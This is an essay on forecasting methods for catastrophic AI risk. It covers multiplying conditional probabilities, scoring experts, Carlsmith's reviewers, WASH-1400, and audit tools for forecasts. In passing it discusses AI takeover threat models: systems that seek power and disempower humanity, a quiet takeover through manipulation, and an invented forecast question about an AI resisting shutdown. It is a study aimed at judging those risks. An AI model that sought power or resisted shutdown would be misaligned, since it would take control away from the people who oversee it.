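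Froolow's respondents also gave a higher figure when asked directly (23.2%) than the one obtained by multiplying their factors (18.7%). All three cases are consistent with multiplication producing numbers that are too low, but they are equally consistent with direct estimates being too high or covering more routes to catastrophe than the chain of factors does.

An estimate can also be checked against a second decomposition. Good Judgment's superforecasters also put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, given AGI by 2070, at 6%. Those multiply to 2.4%, twelve times the product of the six medians. But the second chain allows 130 more years for the catastrophe, so its total should be higher. The totals would be directly comparable only if both chains used the same event and the same deadline.

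The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk directly rather than by multiplying premises. Its eleven forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Individual answers ran from 3% to 91.5%. Their other answers allow a rough cross-check. They gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100, so their figure for 2070 should lie between the two. They also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying that by the chance of AGI by 2070 gives a total between 12% and 28%, which includes the 25%. However, the questions cover slightly different events, and the range is wide enough that the forecasts could be very inconsistent and still pass this check.

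Samotsvety estimated 38% and Good Judgment 6% on nearly the same question, and both groups recruited people with strong forecasting records. Some of the gap may come from who joined, since the five Samotsvety members who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism beforehand gave 23%. That is still nearly four times Good Judgment's estimate, and a reviewer might have trusted both groups equally.

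### Waiting for the factors to come due

Some factors concern events whose outcomes will be known long before any catastrophe. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which has the longest chain of factors in the AI debate, shows how much a reviewer can learn by waiting for those outcomes. It estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour. The paper was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The table shows what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed in 2023.

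| Factor, given the earlier ones | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
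| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called the result "a much lower number than we otherwise intuit", so their direct estimate was higher, though they didn't give a figure. They argued that the multiple-stage objection didn't apply, because they had adjusted each factor for the earlier ones. For example, they assumed that a world on track for such AI would build chip factories much faster and face a higher risk of war.

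In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one reader kept all ten numbers but changed the structure. He added three possible surprises that could put a delayed world back on schedule, such as the opposite of a depression, and gave each a 5% chance. The total rose from 0.4% to 14.2%. With a 1% chance for each surprise, it was around 3%. Nearly all of the increase comes from probabilities he made up for illustration, so 14.2% isn't a corrected forecast. But it shows that the 0.4% depends on treating such surprises as practically impossible, and the person who replied to him conceded that including them was "very reasonable".

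In 2026, three years after the forecast, its ten factors still provide little evidence of its accuracy. Each covers the period to 2043, so none could have failed yet. Researchers may already have the right algorithms, but nobody can confirm that until a system built with them does nearly all human work. The derailment factors are even harder to judge. The 95% chance of avoiding derailment by a depression combines a 10% chance of a severe depression with a 50% chance that it would delay AGI past 2043. A depression in 2030 would be obvious, but people would have to wait until 2043 to see whether AGI was late, and they might still disagree about the cause.

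Many of the factors will probably never be scored. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates imply a 2.3% chance that the first four steps all happen, and the fifth estimate applies only if they do.

Even a factor that resolves provides little evidence by itself. If the first factor comes true, the 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 and a critic who said 90% gets 0.01, but the outcome was only 1.5 times as likely under the critic's forecast. Replacing 60% with 100% would raise the overall estimate from 0.4% to 0.67%, before any change to the later factors.

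Related forecasts with earlier deadlines can help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. This gives some reason to think the 60% for algorithms, estimated at about that time, was too low.

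Hardware forecasts erred in the other direction. Open Philanthropy (2023), now called Coefficient Giving, analysed forecasts it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, after 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The analyst doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI progress. The data stop in mid-2023, so they are little help in judging whether 46% was a good estimate for chips and power. But they show that one group can be too cautious about one factor and too optimistic about another, so applying a single correction to all ten factors would be a mistake.

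Sanders also made a forecast that will resolve sooner. The paper used the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence that AI lacked some fundamental algorithm. When a reader pressed him, he gave a 75% chance that a tourist in an unfamiliar city would still drive better than a self-driving car in 2030. If the self-driving car is better by then, one of the paper's main arguments will look weaker, even though none of its ten factors will have been scored.

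A reviewer can ask for near-term forecasts from the start. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. For each factor, the assessor could forecast at least one such milestone and write down beforehand how much each possible result would change her estimate, which would make the result harder to explain away.

A forecaster may find that hardly any result would change her estimate much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe from it by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best to reduce the difference between the groups by only about one percentage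 point. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Many questions about AI capabilities, which are the easiest to score, would have changed few minds in either group.

### Scoring the experts on other questions

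The classical model, developed by Roger Cooke, scores experts instead of their estimates of the quantities of interest. An analyst also asks them "seed" questions, whose answers she knows or will soon know but the experts don't. Experts usually answer each question with a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four bands. For a well-calibrated expert, these bands should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across the seed questions.

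The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least this badly by chance. For N seed questions, write p for the share of true values a band should contain and s for the share it did contain. The analyst calculates

2N × sum over the bands of s × ln(s/p)

and looks up how often chance alone would produce a value that large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 seeds, the bands should contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. One with 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores 0.006. Their 90% ranges contained the truth 80% and 60% of the time, yet the first expert's calibration score is about 100 times higher.

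A separate information score rewards narrow distributions, so an expert can't score well overall just by giving very wide ranges. The analyst multiplies the calibration and information scores to get each expert's weight, and usually drops anyone whose calibration score falls below a threshold.

Hanea and Nane explain that the method assumes performance on the seeds predicts performance on the questions of interest. They prefer seeds from the same field whose answers become known just after the interviews. In their example, experts meet in November 2019 to forecast the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. For the seeds, the experts estimate the same share for 2015 to 2018, which an official report will publish a month later.

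Sometimes there are no data for writing seed questions on the exact subject. When a parasite had just appeared in a new species of oyster, analysts used seeds about related parasites and oysters. Seeds for a catastrophe estimate would also mostly come from related subjects, and Hanea and Nane say it is not yet known how well experts transfer their knowledge to neighbouring subjects. Seeds should also match the format of the real questions, so an analyst whose factors are probabilities of events should test experts on event probabilities, preferably conditional ones.

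The closest thing to such a test for catastrophic risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast risks up to 2100 and also answered questions with much earlier deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall.

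AI experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters at about 2%. The two groups scored equally on the near-term questions, so those scores give a reviewer no reason to prefer either figure.

Both groups could also be wrong in the same direction. A secondary account, the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reports that both badly underestimated near-term AI progress, and that superforecasters gave only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that later occurred. This should make a reviewer less confident in both groups' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. It is weaker evidence about whether such AI would cause a catastrophe.

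In Good Judgment's table, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and the product of their probabilities is twice his. For the last three premises, their product is 49 times lower than his. Benchmark questions test the first premise best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the resolved tournament questions as covering AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. These questions hardly touch on whether an AI system could disempower humanity. No outcome could settle the sixth premise, which Carlsmith considers substantially a matter of ethics rather than forecasting.

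A forecaster's record on short-term questions is some evidence about their long-term forecasts, because someone who is badly overconfident about next year probably won't be well calibrated about 2070. But a good score on questions about next year doesn't show skill at forecasting decades ahead, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls extending forecasting methods to long horizons an open problem.

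### How many rare events a test needs

A forecaster can also be well calibrated at 60% or 80% but badly calibrated at 1%. Her record at 1% takes far longer to build up, because events she considers that unlikely seldom happen.

Suppose she says 1% for many independent events, and a reviewer wants to find out whether such events really happen 3% of the time. He wants at most a 5% chance of accusing her wrongly and an 80% chance of catching her if the true rate is 3%. Write p₀ for the forecast rate and p₁ for the true one. With the usual bell-curve approximation and a two-sided test, the number of questions he needs is

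n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80%. The numerator is (0.195 + 0.143)², or about 0.115, and the denominator is 0.0004, so he needs about 290 resolved questions. Around three of the events would happen if she is right and nine if she isn't. The approximation is rough with so few events, and an exact calculation gives about 340.

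| Forecast | True rate | Questions needed (approximate formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 47 |
| 1% | 3% | 290 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,900 |

The tournament's 38 questions are too few even for the first row, which covers a large error on moderate probabilities. Questions about related events also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. If they come in groups of ten, such as ten benchmarks that all depend on the same improvement in AI, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the reviewer needs 1.9 times as many questions, or about 550 for the second row.

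Decomposition can make an expert's calibration easier to check. A chain's factors are often moderate probabilities even if its product is tiny, and the table shows that a reviewer can check calibration at such probabilities with dozens of questions instead of thousands. But good calibration on separate events doesn't show that the expert can estimate the probability of a fifth step given that the first four have happened. To test that, the reviewer has to ask her conditional questions, and can score only those whose conditions come true.

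### An experiment on the main question

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes an experiment to test whether multiplying conditional probabilities gives better-calibrated forecasts than judging the event as a whole. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, randomly assigned to decompose it or to use a control method. Working in parallel, they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours.

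An experiment with 35 forecasts per method would make a good pilot, but it is too small to answer the question. The margins of error that Bosse and colleagues published imply that the Brier score for a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.22. The experiment would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average score of about 0.15, which is larger than either method's entire score in Bosse's subquestion test.

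A more realistic improvement would be 0.02. Detecting it would take about 1,900 questions per method if each method got different questions, but only about 310 if both got the same ones, because hard questions would then worsen both methods' scores equally. The lower figure assumes that the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.13, as it did in Bosse's test. That test used language models, and people would probably vary more, so 310 is a minimum.

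Those 310 questions could have ordinary probabilities. Another 340 should be about rare events, to test calibration near 1%. Every question should go to three groups, with different people in each:

- one makes a direct estimate, writing down its reasons;
- one receives ready-made factors and estimates each given the earlier ones;
- one chooses its own factors.

All three groups should get the same background information and the same time. This controls for extra effort, which may explain why GPT-4 did better with multiplied chains in niplav's test. With two people per group on each question, the experiment needs 3,900 forecasts. At 20 minutes each, these would take 1,300 hours, or ten hours each for about 130 people. A budget of $231,000, the size of the contract Open Philanthropy recommended for Good Judgment's superforecaster review, would pay them nearly $180 an hour.

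Good questions will be harder to find than funding. Each must involve several steps in sequence and be answerable within a year or two. Bills are one source, since most fail somewhere between introduction and signature. Sales are another source. A commenter on the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* says that businesses estimate the share of customers who will complete a purchase by multiplying together the shares who get through each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Companies have records that could test this claim. The organisers should choose bills and products whose outcomes don't all depend on the same vote or the same recession.

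Some chains should end in likely outcomes, such as an incumbent in a safe seat winning both a primary and a general election. Most bills fail, so a method that simply lowers every forecast could do well on bills alone, but it would do poorly on likely outcomes. The researchers should also fit the same statistical correction to each group's forecasts on half of the questions and test it on the other half. If the advantage of multiplying disappears after the correction, decomposition was only shifting the forecasts, and forecasters could get the same benefit without it.

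## Publishing the estimate so that others can check it

An experiment of that size would take a lot of organising, and people will keep publishing factored estimates in the meantime. They often defend the method as transparent. That is easier to test than the claim that factoring improves calibration, because several factored estimates have had detailed public reviews.

### What Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about

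Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report to give their own probabilities for his premises. Twelve of these reviews are public. The reviewers' overall estimates of the risk by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. None of these estimates is a guide to the risk today. The table covers the nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise.

| Premise, by 2070 | Lowest | Median | Highest |
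|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 0.1% | 65% | 80% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 10% | 63% | 90% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 0.5% | 50% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 50% | 90% | 98% |
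| **Each reviewer's own product** | **0.00002%** | **3.5%** | **44%** |

A reader who saw only the totals would learn that these people disagreed by a factor of about two million, but not why. The factors show that much of the gap comes from two answers by one reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad. He put the chance that safe systems are much harder to build at 0.1%, and the chance of disempowerment at 0.5%. Replacing both with Carlsmith's answers, which were each 40%, raises Thorstad's product from 0.00002% to 0.7%.

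The other eight reviewers' products range from 0.4% to 44%. On a logarithmic scale, the premises about the difficulty of building safe systems and about disempowerment each account for roughly a quarter of that variation. Feasibility accounts for about a fifth and incentives for almost none, so these reviewers would gain little by debating incentives.

Factors can also reveal disagreement between people whose totals match. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance that dangerous ones would do great damage if deployed. The engineer put these chances at 90% and 10%. If somebody built affordable APS systems tomorrow, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, but the engineer's only to 2.5%.

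To check the estimate, readers need each reviewer's full set of answers, because medians can mislead. The six medians in the table multiply to 9.6%, almost three times the median of the reviewers' own products. The full answers also show that some reviewers were consistently optimistic and others consistently pessimistic. Across the eight reviewers, the variance of the products on a logarithmic scale is about twice what it would be if each person's answers were unrelated. That implies an average correlation of about 0.25 between answers, although eight people are too few to measure it well.

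### What the factors leave out

The table doesn't show why the reviewers chose their numbers. Five of the twelve brought up "warning shots", smaller accidents that might alert people to the danger before a catastrophe. The anonymous engineer expected warning shots to help prevent serious damage, and gave the premise about such damage 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo thought there were many ways a suitable warning might not come, and gave the same premise 90%. This looks like one of the most important disagreements in the group, but warning shots are not among Carlsmith's factors, so readers can find it only because the reviewers also wrote down their reasons. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, wanted warning shots to be a separate factor.

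A table also cannot show that its list of factors is good. Eli Lifland thought the premises missed some routes to disaster, and that organising the argument around avoiding catastrophe, rather than reaching safety, made people's estimates too low. At a later workshop on Carlsmith's argument, participants found that the criterion of a trillion dollars of damage fitted poorly with some scenarios, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. They also pointed out that even if safe systems are hard to build, some may exist and help with defence, so anyone estimating the later premises has to average over very different situations.

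People may also understand a premise differently without anyone noticing. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one forecaster gave two sets of numbers because "strategic awareness", part of the definition of an APS system, could mean two things. Carlsmith averaged them. Another forecaster was recorded as answering 0.01% on several questions, but Carlsmith thought the written review implied answers such as "no answer" or "less than 0.5%". He could correct these entries because the forecasters had written explanations.

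### A reactor study that few people could follow

The Rasmussen report on reactor safety (WASH-1400, 1975) is the best-documented case of a decomposition that was useful but overconfident. Its analysts estimated the chance of a core melt by dividing the reactor into subsystems and estimating how often each would fail. The NRC stated in its press release for the study that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

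After a congressman raised doubts about the study, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method and recommended using it more widely. But they couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain only that the analysts had understated its uncertainty, which the study put at a factor of five. Their reasons included scarce data and poor treatment of failures with a common cause.

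They also called the study "inscrutable", because readers could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end. The detail had made expert review harder. Most policymakers and members of the public read only the executive summary, which understated the uncertainty and the possible consequences of an accident. Some readers mistook the study's medians for means, and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did.

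One calculation shows how much a single assumption can change an estimate. The analysts wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. One rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion times (10⁻¹²). If all the rods fail in 1% of the cases where one does, the probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The analysts had no good way to choose between these models, so they took the geometric mean and got one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

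Lewis and colleagues thought this calculation had caused perhaps more uproar than any other probability issue in the study, though it was no more important to the conclusions than others. Critics focused on it because its mathematics was clear enough for them to prove it wrong, while arguments about the study's subjective judgements tended to end with each side calling the other mistaken. A reviewer of any factored estimate can also mistakenly spend her time on the parts that are easy to check rather than the ones that matter most.

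In January 1979, the NRC accepted the group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. But it still supported wider use of the method, and told its staff they could use the method to compare the importance of different accidents where the data allowed. It also ordered its staff to attach the review to any future copy of the study.

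Two months later, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. As the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts, WASH-1400 had identified small leaks of cooling water and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained a few months earlier that the NRC paid too little attention to these dangers in its research and regulation. The accident suggests that WASH-1400's analysis of how accidents develop was valuable, but it doesn't show that the study's overall probability was right.

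Reviewers never settled whether the overall estimate was too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. Both reviews found that the study understated its uncertainty, but Lewis's group wouldn't say whether the central estimate was too high or too low.

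### Whether sub-questions explain a disagreement

People who disagree about a risk can look for a more specific question whose answer would bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI. It has also developed conditional trees, which arrange such questions in branches. Forecasters then estimate the probability of catastrophe on each branch.

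To see why this is difficult, suppose both groups consider whether, by 2030, an AI system will have seriously resisted being shut down. This question and the figures in the table are invented, except for the last row, which gives the groups' real estimates of the overall risk by 2100.

| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 60% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if "yes" | 30% | 0.5% |
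| Risk of catastrophe if "no" | 5% | 0.025% |
| Overall risk | 20% | 0.12% |

The groups are now about 20 percentage points apart. A "no" would reduce the gap to 5 points, but a "yes" would increase it to 29.5. The sceptics expect a "no", so on average they expect the gap to halve. The concerned group expects it to stay almost the same. If both groups gave the same probability of a "yes", neither would expect any change on average, as long as the concerned group's estimate stayed higher either way. So the question can help only if the groups expect different answers and at least one of them would change its mind.

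In the real collaboration, even the best questions would have closed little of the gap between the groups. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, didn't seem to be a major source of disagreement. The institute found substantial evidence that the groups' different long-term expectations explained some of the gap. Two people can agree on every factor in a chain that ends in 2100 and still disagree about how dangerous AI is, because one of them expects the catastrophe after 2100.

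### Tools that record the reasoning

In 2023, a team of modellers turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive program. Users can move a slider for each premise, substitute any reviewer's numbers and see how the overall probability changes. They can also give weight to broader arguments about AI that don't follow Carlsmith's steps. The modellers report that a similar program helped end a dispute over old oil platforms off the Californian coast, where 20 of 22 organisations agreed on one plan. That result is encouraging, but the organisations were choosing between practical options for existing structures, and the modellers reporting it favour the method.

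The program multiplies conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did. To represent disagreement, the modellers fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise. The resulting distribution of products implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 15%, whereas three of the twelve public reviewers (25%) did. Twelve people are a small sample, but one would expect a gap in this direction if the program treats a reviewer's answers to different premises as independent, as Froolow's simulation did.

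Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, had a language model record how much each consideration changed its forecast. Their system, AuditForecast, handles yes-or-no questions such as whether a share price will pass some level by a given date. It first calculates a base probability, usually from a standard statistical model, then looks for relevant news that this probability doesn't reflect. It assigns each piece of news a number and multiplies the odds of a "yes" by that number.

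For example, a base probability of 30% is odds of 0.43. If one piece of news doubles the odds, they become 0.86, or a probability of 46%. A second piece that also doubles them raises the probability to 63%. But if both are reports of the same event, the second adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 46%.

The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, meaning that someone who already knew how the question would resolve would learn nothing about one piece from another. AuditForecast tells the language model to merge or drop factors that have the same underlying cause. In a test on 37 questions, the Brier score was better with this check (0.076) than without it (0.082), as expected, but the test is too small to be strong evidence. The check also works only when the model notices the shared cause.

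AuditForecast was more accurate than an ordinary search agent using the same language model. With GPT-5.4, the Brier score fell from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and from 0.103 to 0.087 on those from Kalshi, another prediction market. Some of this improvement may come from using a good statistical model for the base probability rather than from recording the steps.

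The records also let Cao and colleagues look for mistakes after the questions had resolved. On questions about share prices, another language model compared the recorded factors with what had happened. By its ratings, 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction, 66% were about the right size, and the system overstated a factor's effect much more often than it understated it. News of a ceasefire involving Iran drove a broad market rally in April 2026, but the records show that the system left it out of about half of its forecasts for 22 April, even though its search summaries often mentioned it.

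Such errors would be much harder to find in an ordinary written forecast. But this kind of audit depends on knowing the outcome, and hindsight may have made the important news seem more obvious to the language model doing the judging. A reviewer of a catastrophic-risk estimate can read the same kind of record, but can't yet learn which factors were exaggerated.

### Allowing for a flawed model

Even a well-documented estimate can have the wrong structure. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that anyone who calculates a very small risk should also allow for the chance that the calculation is flawed. By the law of total probability,

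total risk = P(model is sound) × product + P(model is flawed) × risk if it is flawed

Suppose an assessor's factors multiply to 1%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that her list of factors is seriously wrong, and in that case she would put the risk at 10%. Her total estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, and 2 percentage points of that come from the case where the list is wrong. If more work on the factors halved their product to 0.5%, the total would fall only to 2.4%. She would do better to spend that time looking for flaws in the list.

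The correction matters most for very small products. Suppose the factors multiply to one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and the risk in that case is one in a thousand. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the product. Similarly, if the analysts had given even a 1% chance to the model in which control rods often fail together, the probability of losing all three would have been at least one in 100 million, ten times their answer. WASH-1400 started from the idea of averaging over models, weighted by how likely each was to be right. Lewis and colleagues accepted that idea but objected to the shortcut the analysts used instead.

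The correction's two extra numbers are direct estimates, which are just as hard to check as the ones the assessor hoped to avoid. In the first example, changing the risk in the flawed case from 10% to 2% lowers the total from 2.8% to 1.2%, and changing it to 30% raises the total to 6.8%. Participants in the workshop on Carlsmith's argument recommended giving broader arguments as much weight as his chain. If that is taken to mean a 50% chance that the structure is wrong, the total in the first example becomes 5.5%. The correction can also lower an estimate, if the product is higher than the risk in the flawed case. An assessor who has already added something for routes that skip a step shouldn't count those routes again in the correction.

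### What to publish

An assessor who wants others to be able to check her estimate should publish:

- **The exact event and deadline, with a definition of each factor.** One of Good Judgment's forecasters found two meanings in a single term, and gave different numbers for each.
- **Every expert's full set of answers.** The medians of Carlsmith's reviewers multiply to almost three times their median product.
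- **The reason for each number, and what would change it.** Five reviewers brought up warning shots, which appear nowhere in the list of factors.
- **How the calculation treats dependence, and the result under other assumptions.** For the control rods, two assumptions about dependence gave answers a million times apart.
- **What the ranges mean, and how often the same experts' ranges contained the truth on test questions.** Reviewers of WASH-1400 agreed that its ranges were too narrow.
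- **A direct estimate made before multiplying.** Most of Carlsmith's reviewers seem to have calculated theirs from their factors.
- **The chance that the structure is wrong, and the total after allowing for it.** Several of Carlsmith's reviewers objected to his list of premises as well as his numbers.
- **A summary that puts the uncertainty beside the main figure and says whether that figure is a mean or a median.** Most readers of WASH-1400 saw only its executive summary, and some mistook its medians for means.
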